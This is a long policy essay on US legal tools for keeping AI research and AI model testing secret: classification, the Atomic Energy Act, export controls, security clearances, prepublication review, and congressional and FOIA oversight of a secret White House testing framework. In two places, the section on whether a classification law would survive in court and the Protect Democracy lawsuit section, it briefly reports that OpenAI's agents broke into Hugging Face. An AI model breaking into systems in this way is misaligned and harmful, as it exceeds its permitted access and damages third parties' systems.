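Ordinary classification would cover most of what Aschenbrenner wants if the researchers joined willingly. If the Pentagon paid a company to develop a training method, officials could classify the method and require everyone who worked on it to sign nondisclosure agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval.

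Executive Order 13526 doesn't cover a method that a company invents with its own money, because the government neither owns nor controls the method. In October 2026 Trump told TIME that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Owning some shares would not by itself let officials control who reads a company's research.

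The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, goes much further. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have declassified. This information is classified even if nobody has marked it as such and its author doesn't work for the government. If a physicist worked out a new warhead design at home, it would be classified as soon as it was written down, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act makes it a crime to share Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and sets a lesser penalty for someone who only had reason to believe it would be used that way.

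The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover a general method for training AI, but it might cover some of what a model writes. If a chatbot put together a working warhead design from public physics, the answer would be Restricted Data under a literal reading of the Act as soon as it appeared, even if neither the user nor the company had a clearance.

Congress first let the patent office keep some private inventions secret in 1917, as Mark and Scher note. Under the current law, which dates from 1951, a defence agency that thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security can have the office order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation. In the study of wartime patents described earlier, such orders seemed to discourage research in the affected fields for years.

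In 1987, three Israeli computer scientists received one of these orders after applying for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password or other secret. At the Army's request, the patent office ordered them not to discuss the invention, although they had already lectured on it in several countries. Officials withdrew the order after other researchers protested. An AI company can avoid such orders by keeping its training methods as trade secrets and never applying for patents.

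Export controls can apply to private research even if nobody has applied for a patent. One set of rules covers technical information about military goods, and another covers information about goods with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Foreigners hold many of the key technical jobs in American AI, so strict controls on training methods could force companies to divide their research teams.

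But both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. The exemption for civilian goods covers anything published without limits on further distribution, including on an open website, while the military exemption lists acceptable channels, such as libraries, bookshops and university research that would ordinarily be published. Export controls are therefore better at keeping unpublished work inside a company than at stopping a scientist who wants to publish. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise restricted who could use the two models but didn't stop anyone from writing about how they worked.

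A model's answers can be harder to exempt than its training data, because a model may combine public facts into something nobody has published, and it gives the result to one user. The Law Reform Institute and an expert on the military rules tested models from four American developers. Every model produced information that was probably detailed enough to be controlled in at least one category. The institute didn't build anything from the answers, so the test didn't show whether they would work.

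### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one case has directly tested the Restricted Data rules under the First Amendment. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland, who had no clearance, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing the article.

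The government had lost a similar case eight years earlier, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were about the past, and because the government had cited no law that allowed a court to stop their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed it. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes enormous resources. He weighed a delay in publishing against the risk of nuclear war, and in March he issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks publication while the case continues.

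The magazine appealed. That September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter in which another amateur researcher gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret from the moment they are conceived. The order lasted about six months, until the government could no longer stop the information from spreading. Because it came from a single trial judge, other courts don't have to follow it.

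### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s the dispute moved from bomb designs to software. The State Department treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Officials let Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it but refused to let him export a disk containing the same programs. Karn sued and lost in the trial court, and an appeals court later sent the case back because the rules had changed.

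Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper explaining it along with its source code, the version that programmers read. The government told him he would need a licence. A trial court agreed with him that source code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow proper review by a court.

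The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that ruling so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed the rules to let people post most encryption source code online. The case eventually ended without a final decision on the main question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment protected source code, but that a judge weighing the government's reasons for restricting code should consider what the code can do. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the restriction Junger had challenged was lawful.

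The encryption cases gave researchers a good argument that they may publish code written for people to read. The cases did not settle how dangerous a program must be before the government may restrict it, or whether software that only a machine can read, the closest parallel to a model's weights, is also protected.

### Whether a classification law would survive in court

Mark and Scher apply these precedents to a law that would classify AI research. They favour strong controls on AI, which makes their doubts about such a law somewhat more credible. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because no agency now has the power and courts are reluctant to read powers of great economic or political importance into old laws. The First Amendment would probably protect academic AI research, and company research too, though perhaps less strongly.

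A ban on publishing AI research done outside the government would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops someone from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They doubt that predictions about future AI could show this, whereas everyone already knew what the hydrogen bomb could do.

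They believe a licence to release a model would stand a better chance, provided the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals to a court and made the government justify each refusal. They also cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was coming.

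Mark and Scher's main conclusion seems right, but some of the steps are less secure than they look. The test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which only one other justice joined. The Court's own opinion found that the government had failed to meet a heavy burden and did not adopt Stewart's test. Judge Warren did apply the test against *The Progressive*, and he found that modest help to a foreign weapons programme met it. A future court could follow him and accept a weaker showing than Mark and Scher expect.

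They also argue that weights get no protection because the Ninth Circuit refused to treat machine-readable code as speech, but the panel in Bernstein's case expressed no opinion on that question. Weights may still turn out to be unprotected, since nobody reads them to learn an idea.

The government would probably have more trouble showing that the danger is "immediate" than that it is serious. Since Mark and Scher wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, so officials could now point to real harm by AI. They would still have to connect such harm to the paper they wanted to suppress. A rival who reads about a better training method needs months and many chips to use it, and a judge could reasonably call the danger too remote. The government would have a much easier case against a paper containing a working attack on hospital software, because a reader could use it the same day.

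Even a valid law would be hard to enforce after a leak. Prosecutors often have to reveal more secrets to prove that the leaked ones mattered, so agencies sometimes prefer to discipline the leaker quietly, but they have little power to do that to a researcher who doesn't work for them.

### The NSA's attempt at voluntary review

American officials once tried to persuade researchers outside government to accept secrecy without a law. Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in cryptography. Then academics began publishing strong new methods, including public-key encryption, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee, acting on his own initiative, wrote to an engineering society to warn that its members might break export law by presenting such work at an international conference. The following year the NSA obtained patent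 secrecy orders on two privately developed inventions, one of them by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. It dropped both orders after public protests.

Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, then looked for an arrangement that academics might accept. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, formed a study group of NSA officials and researchers. In 1981 the group proposed that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would reply promptly and explain its objections as far as it could, and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary limits would harm research and weaken the security of civilian computers.

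Some researchers sent papers to the NSA for review, and the agency asked for few changes. Its restraint made the arrangement tolerable to researchers, but it also meant that the review had little effect on what they published. Meanwhile, banks and software companies wanted good encryption, and cryptographers in other countries had no reason to consult the NSA.

A 1989 dispute showed how weak the arrangement had become. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had written a paper on new encryption methods. The NSA objected to its publication, and Xerox withheld it. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed the restrictions, and he posted it on the internet, where it reached readers around the world before anyone could recall it.

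A similar review of AI papers would face the same difficulties, though it might work better among a few companies. If five or six did most of the work on a dangerous method, they could agree to consult the government before publishing, and would notice if one of them broke the agreement. But the agreement would not bind researchers abroad, and a company that knew its rivals were about to publish would have little reason to wait.

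### Between nuclear physics and cryptography

AI research resembles nuclear physics mainly in what it takes to use the results. Training a leading model requires huge numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, as making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Few organisations can afford it, and a government can track large data centres more easily than ideas. The worst possible harm may also be very large and irreversible.

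The ideas themselves spread more like cryptography. A training method can fit in a few pages of mathematics and code, and thousands of people outside government understand enough to improve it. Businesses want it for ordinary purposes, and defenders need it as they need encryption. A hospital, for example, can use an AI model to find flaws in its own software. Outsiders can also find faults that the inventors missed, which is Kokotajlo's main reason for wanting them to see the work. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

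Neither comparison fits the finished weights. Someone who steals a model can run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it, whereas a stolen bomb design still has to be built. Scarce chips therefore protect a trained model much less than they protect a training method. Mark and Scher add that the hardware needed to develop AI may become cheaper and more widely available, which would further weaken the nuclear comparison.

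Companies already keep much of their research secret without a government order. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that the leading developers had stopped publishing their technical advances, and the First Amendment doesn't oblige them to start again. A classification law would therefore have the least effect on the companies whose methods would be most useful to a rival. It would most burden universities and small laboratories, where researchers still expect to publish and outside work on AI safety often takes place.

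## How clearances divide people who work on AI risk

Officials can control who works on secret AI tests without a new law, because they already decide who gets a clearance. A researcher without one can study a danger for years and never learn what the government's testers found. The rules for granting clearances therefore affect who can notice a mistake in a classified test.

### How someone gets a clearance

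People can't apply for a clearance on their own. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) lets an agency request one only for somebody with a demonstrated, foreseeable need for classified information. In practice, the person needs a job with an agency or contractor, or at least a conditional offer of one. A company also needs its own clearance, and an agency or another cleared company has to sponsor it. A non-profit that tests models without a government contract usually has no sponsor.

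The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past jobs, homes, relatives, money and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of these investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors. Trained officials then decide whether the evidence shows loyalty, honesty, good judgement and freedom from pressure. Under the 1995 order, they must refuse the clearance if they have any doubt.

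Common grounds for refusing a clearance include unpaid debts, criminal conduct, dishonest answers and close ties to people whom a foreign government could threaten. Open Casebook notes that drug use is a key screening factor. Mental health counselling can't count against an applicant on its own, and under the order it can count in the applicant's favour.

Someone denied a clearance can ask for the reasons, reply in writing and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But an agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that it would reveal classified information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left judges very little room to question a denial. A researcher who suspected that officials had denied her a clearance for criticising their tests would find it very hard to prove.

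Britain's system also depends on a sponsor. Its two main clearances are Security Check, for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for about five years for the first and ten for the second. Britain reserves many cleared posts for British nationals, but not all of them, so a foreign researcher has a somewhat better chance there than in the United States.

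### How long it takes

DCSA's latest averages for contractors, as the trade site ClearanceJobs reported them, are:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At both levels, officials take longer to decide a case than investigators take to investigate it. These averages cover every case, but older figures left out the slowest tenth, so comparing the totals doesn't show how much the wait has changed.

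The contractor figures are a better guide for an AI evaluator than other official figures, which look more favorable. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the body in charge of vetting reform, gives an average of 148 days for the group that includes Top Secret cases and 85 days for the group that includes Secret ones, against targets of 75 and 40. These averages omit the slowest tenth of cases, and they include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out.

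The older figures were also unreliable. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timing data it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of the data Congress and the public had seen for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. It found the errors by recalculating averages from individual cases, which nobody could do with only the published averages.

About 80 per cent of workers going through vetting can start their jobs before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate covers many kinds of government work, and only about half of agencies supplied data for it. Workers who start early may still be unable to see classified information, because officials can grant temporary access during an investigation only in exceptional circumstances.

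### Citizenship

Only American citizens can hold a clearance, which excludes even long-term permanent residents. The main exception for foreigners is the Limited Access Authorization, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes as a permit to see information classified no higher than Secret for one project. The agency needs a compelling reason and has to be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life. The person can't see anything that the United States would withhold from their home country. A Chinese biologist would therefore have almost no chance of checking a classified test, even if they knew the subject better than any American.

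There is no reliable public count of how many frontier AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and the companies don't publish their own numbers. The closest estimate, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the country in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The share of foreign nationals must be lower, because many immigrants have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad.

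Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used data on authors at a leading AI conference in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 per cent in China. Six years later, 87 of the 100 researchers from China were still at American institutions. Some have probably become citizens, but permanent residents usually have to wait five years to apply.

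Newer recruits are also often foreign. About 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities come from abroad, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that certified applications for skilled-worker visas rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. These figures count new applications, so they don't measure the foreign share of either workforce.

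### Twenty evaluators

Suppose an agency wants twenty of the country's leading AI researchers to check a Top Secret hacking test. The table shows how they would move through the clearance system. Only the 70 per cent figure comes from data, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Basis | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The agency picks its researchers | Invented | 20 |
| American citizens | 70 per cent, or 14, are foreign-born or foreign-educated; assume half of those are citizens | 13 |
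| Citizens with a sponsor | Assume 8 of the 13 | 8 |
| People who finish the process | Assume one gives up or fails | 7 |
| People cleared when the model arrives | Assume two already hold clearances | 2 |

The other five would wait an average of 243 days from the start of their cases. If their cases started on the day the model arrived, their clearances would come through, on average, about seven months after the government's 30 days of early access under EO 14409 ended.

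If three-quarters of the 14 immigrants are citizens, about nine of the twenty people eventually get clearances, compared with about five if only a quarter are.

A smaller group is likely to miss more. If each researcher independently has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular fault in the test, twenty researchers have an 88 per cent chance of catching it, seven have a 52 per cent chance and two have a 19 per cent chance. In practice the seven might do worse, because people who already have a sponsor are more likely to share the government's assumptions about how attackers work.

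Officials could shorten the delay by clearing a pool of experts before any model arrives, if they could show a foreseeable need. They could also avoid the wait by using research centres whose staff already hold clearances. The seven foreign nationals would remain excluded in either case.

### Nationality limits inside companies

Nationality can also affect who works on unclassified tests, as in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order kept Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

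Even without such a ban, export rules on sharing controlled information with foreign nationals could apply to a chemical or biological weapons test, because the test might draw such information out of a model. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects that companies may have to exclude some employees from weapons tests, but it argues against denying them access to models in general. It recommends light checks for most staff and much stricter ones for the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards.

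Supporters of tougher rules can point to two criminal cases. An OpenAI employee, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, was charged with hiding a recorder in a conference room, and a former Google engineer was convicted in January of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wants mandatory background checks and perhaps limits on hiring foreigners. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* quotes him as "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, but reports no evidence for the number.

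A citizenship rule would stop some spies, but it would also exclude many honest researchers. It wouldn't stop American spies such as Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who both held clearances while working for Moscow. Checks on a person's contacts and conduct apply to citizens too, so they seem better suited to the problem.

### Review before publication

People who leave cleared work lose their access but keep most of their obligations. Their nondisclosure agreement lasts for life. Many, including former CIA and NSA employees and people who have seen the most sensitive intelligence, have to submit their writing for government review before publishing it. Investigators can also request their financial and travel records, on certain grounds, for up to three years after their access ends.

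Five former officials challenged these review systems in *Edgar v. Haines*, arguing that the rules were vague, gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Timothy Edgar, had been a privacy lawyer in the intelligence director's office. Another, the former counterterrorism investigator Mark Fallon, waited more than eight months for the government to review his book on the abuse of prisoners, and reviewers made 113 cuts.

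In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. It relied on *Snepp v. United States*, the 1980 case about a former CIA officer's book, and held that the restrictions were reasonable for people who had accepted them in exchange for access to secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. In the 1990s two of the three judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case objected to similar faults in export licensing, but Bernstein had never signed an agreement. A researcher who takes a clearance may therefore give up a legal argument that would have worked for an outsider.

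Prepublication review can slow open research even if officials cut nothing. Suppose an evaluator leaves the NSA for a university, where she and two uncleared colleagues write a paper on how to test models for hacking ability. She sends it for review and misses a conference deadline while she waits. A reviewer then asks her to remove one technique because it resembles a classified one, although her colleagues thought of it themselves. They can't be told whether the resemblance is real, so they don't know whether to keep working on it.

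Knowledge flows into the cleared group much more easily than out of it. A cleared evaluator can read every public paper, attend open conferences and try an outsider's method on a secret test. If the method fails, she can't tell the outsider why without authorisation. She may have to stay silent at a conference while a speaker repeats a mistake that her team corrected a year earlier. Outsiders then keep making the mistake, and the cleared team loses the help of people who might have improved on its correction.

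Agencies can pass knowledge from cleared to uncleared people when they choose to. The NNSA did so when it wrote its warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier at a level it could share. But that required someone with the right expertise and authority, whereas cleared people can use an open paper without asking anyone.

### Ellsberg's warning

In December 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked at the Pentagon, gave advice to Henry Kissinger, who was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Less than three years later, Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers. He recounts the conversation with Kissinger in his 2002 memoir *Secrets*.

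Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive clearances whose names were secret. He predicted that Kissinger would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about government for years without the information. Within weeks, he would start to think everyone else was a fool. When an expert without clearances spoke to him, he would wonder what the expert would say if he knew the secrets, and he would stop listening. It would take him years to learn how often the secret information was wrong. Ellsberg warned that Kissinger might become "something like a moron", unable to learn from most people in the world.

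The story rests on Ellsberg's memory, and he had strong views about secrecy by the time he published it. Some research supports part of it. In 2014 the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported that people gave information more weight in foreign policy decisions when it was labeled secret. But their subjects were members of the public, who may trust the label more than officials who read flawed secret reports every day.

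Events before the Iraq war also fit the warning. In March 2003 international inspectors reported finding no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed their judgement, but they turned out to be right. Access to secrets may not explain his mistake, since he also had political reasons to believe the case for war. Some American experts with clearances had also doubted part of the evidence.

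People with security clearances could miss accurate forecasts by not listening to people without them. American intelligence agencies sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011, and the journalist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers, who had only public information, were about 30 per cent more accurate than analysts who could read secrets. Critics have since argued that much of the gap came from how the organisers combined the volunteers' forecasts. The comparison also doesn't show whether the analysts would have ignored the volunteers.

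People with clearances don't always dismiss outsiders' work. In 2003 the NSA approved the AES cipher for protecting Top Secret information. Two Belgian cryptographers had designed it and won an open NIST competition with it. The NSA had its own cipher designers and could have dismissed the outsiders' design, but accepted it after testing it.

The temptation Ellsberg described is probably real, but institutions can counteract it. AI testers can't ignore the companies' engineers, because they need the engineers' models. They can much more easily ignore a university researcher if all they need from that researcher is an objection to their method.

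### Security officials in AI organisations

Some former senior security officials now work with the companies whose models the government tests. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and its safety and security committee. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an advisory council on national security and the public sector. Its members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and two former heads of the NNSA, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby.

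Retired national security officials know how foreign intelligence services steal secrets, which few AI researchers have had to learn. They also know which agency to call about a dangerous finding, and officials may believe a warning from Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sooner than one from an engineer they have never met. But a retired official still needs a current clearance and a need to know to read classified material, so what they bring is often contacts and experience.

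Hruby led the NNSA when it began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. Her experience could help the company understand what nuclear testers need. But officials who hope to advise a company after leaving government may find it harder to criticise its models while in office. There is no public evidence that this affected the NNSA's work, and outsiders can't check because the agency's findings are secret.

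The other concern is that former officials will bring habits of secrecy. A person who has worked for thirty years under instructions to withhold information when in doubt may think that publishing a test result is reckless. Their records don't always support this concern. Under Nakasone, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows in January 2020 and publicly took credit for finding it, and Cyber Command began posting foreign hackers' malicious software for anyone to study. OpenAI later publicised Astra's possible "critical" hacking ability while Nakasone sat on its board. The leading developers were also keeping their research methods secret for commercial reasons before most of these appointments, so it is hard to tell how much difference the former officials have made.

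Jay Clayton was a corporate lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, before he became director of national intelligence, so the security knowledge he brings to the Super Intelligence Force comes mainly from his office and its staff. After the force's first meeting, he described committees on incident reporting, law enforcement and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. The president's science advisers will separately study AI's risks with outside experts, including Nobel laureates. That study should give people outside the intelligence agencies some influence, if the advisers can publish their disagreements.

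Clayton's other duties may matter more to researchers. As director of national intelligence, he sets vetting policy for people who handle the government's most sensitive information. Scott Kupor, another leader of the force, sets vetting policy for other federal workers. Both sit on the Performance Accountability Council, so they are well placed to speed up vetting for AI specialists. Removing the citizenship requirement would take a change to the president's order.

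### Deciding whether to seek a clearance

A clearance makes most sense for someone who wants to do work that must be done in secret, such as judging a model's answers about warheads or preparing defences against an attack that spies have discovered. It is a poor choice for someone who only wants to keep their options open, because they would need a sponsor anyway and might take on lifelong duties for access they hardly use.

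Before accepting a job, a candidate should ask which level of access it requires, which agreements come with it and whether the duty to submit writing for review lasts for life. The answers differ between agencies. Paying a lawyer who knows the field to read the agreements is worthwhile, particularly for someone who expects to write for a living. A candidate who already has ideas about testing models should publish them or make dated notes before accepting, because it will be harder to show later that the ideas didn't come from secret work.

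Applicants should answer the questionnaire truthfully even when the answers are embarrassing, since officials may be more willing to overlook an old debt than a lie about it. They should also keep earning elsewhere if they can, because the clearance could take longer than the average of eight months. Researchers with many foreign colleagues should find out which contacts and trips they would have to report.

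An agency can end an employee's access to classified information as soon as it decides the job no longer requires it, and that decision is final, but the employee must still keep the secrets they learned. According to GAO, someone who returns after more than five years away has to go through initial vetting again under the newer rules.

People whose main strength is public criticism can often do more good without a clearance. They can publish a criticism the day they finish it, work with colleagues of any nationality and explain a problem to a legislator's uncleared staff. They can also advise cleared teams on scoring rules, statistics and test design, as long as the team keeps those parts unclassified.

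## Whether Congress, courts and the public can check secret testing

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance because they hold elected office. Judges can also read secret records, and an employee who finds something wrong can report it to people authorised to hear it. If these checks worked well, the public would lose less when a test stayed secret. How well they work depends on what each person is allowed to do with the information.

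### What a member learns in a classified briefing

Before they receive classified information, House members must swear not to disclose it, and a senator who discloses it can be expelled under Senate rules. The executive branch still decides what to show them, so a member who doesn't sit on a relevant committee may get very little.

Suppose officials brief a senator about Alder, the invented developer from earlier. They tell her its model solved 22 of 40 tasks, against a threshold of 20. She can ask questions, but officials choose how fully to answer. If she takes notes, she normally has to leave them in secure storage. Since 2021, each senator has been allowed one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, and that aide may also have to follow wars, spying and cyber defence. She can't phone a computer scientist at a university to ask whether 22 is alarming. She can say publicly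 that the briefing worried her, but she can't explain why.

In 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand after officials briefed him on a secret surveillance programme. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers. He locked a copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices. The public read it more than two years later, after the press had exposed the programme.

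The Constitution protects members of Congress from being prosecuted or sued for what they say in congressional proceedings, even if they disclose a secret. Senator Mike Gravel could therefore read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971. A member's own chamber can still punish them, though, and officials may tell them less next time. The Senate intelligence committee can also vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides.

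On 11 July 2023, defence and intelligence officials gave what Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. It covered how the government used AI for national security and what rival countries were doing with it. Senators could name these subjects afterwards but could not repeat what officials had told them, so voters had no way to judge whether the briefing was accurate. The briefing took place before the government had a classified benchmark, so it does not show that Congress has examined one.

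A closed briefing may be classified or merely private. A private briefing, such as the one the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave in September 2026, is closed only because the people in the room want it closed. Members of Congress can repeat what they hear unless they have promised not to, and can ask any expert whether it is right. Officials can also brief members privately about unclassified matters. In the autumn, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use of AI chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they wanted to know about contracts, cybersecurity and whether staff were keeping the records. If officials disclosed nothing classified at such a briefing, security law would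 not stop either man from describing it to reporters.

### Inquiries into the framework

On 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration to explain its plans. They gave it 30 days to reply and argued that a lasting process would need a law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. As members of the minority, they could not compel an answer.

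In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Democrats were still pressing for the text in early October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

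In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which legally require a person to testify or hand over documents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, government surveillance, chip exports and the White House's ties to industry. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An investigation of ties to industry could easily cover the framework, since officials showed it to companies but withheld it from the public.

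*The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, also predicts questions about CAISI, including what evaluations it now does and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. This is a forecast for the firm's clients, not a commitment by any member of Congress.

It is not yet clear which committee would do the work, because the framework involves four departments and different committees oversee each of them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, which could look at all four departments. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas.

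A subpoena can also take years to enforce. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, and he answered its questions in June 2021, after litigation. Trump's order of November 2026, which tells contractors to withhold whatever the White House considers privileged, could delay inquiries to AI companies in the same way.

Congress can get quicker results when the administration needs a new law. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on a 2015 act that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying at the July launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The protections were then due to expire on 30 September, and in August the Senate voted to extend them until 11 December. Members could refuse further extensions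 until they had seen the terms on which companies take part. That would be risky, because companies might stop reporting real flaws if the act lapsed.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The public can try to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. On 7 August Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, and the participants and legal authority for each.

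The group asked the agencies to handle its requests ahead of others. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August without agreeing to do so or giving a date for any records, and the group appealed the next day, according to its lawyer's court declaration (Protect Democracy, 2026). In its third-quarter report, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) listed 144 backlogged requests and 110 processed in those three months. At that pace, the backlog alone would take about four months to clear, so a request in the ordinary queue would have faced a long wait.

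On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and produce the records by 30 September. Its main argument for speed was that developers release new models every few weeks, so a description of the rules could be out of date before an ordinary case ended. It also pointed out in the complaint that OpenAI and outside investigators had published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, while the government had not told safety researchers whether its own review tested for that kind of failure.

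TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the White House argued parts of the review had to stay secret and that its tests could contain classified information. Protect Democracy avoided that dispute in its lawsuit. It said it was not seeking classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds, and wanted only the framework's text, its terms, the participants' names and the rules for granting access.

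The first records, 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out almost everything. Marcus found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

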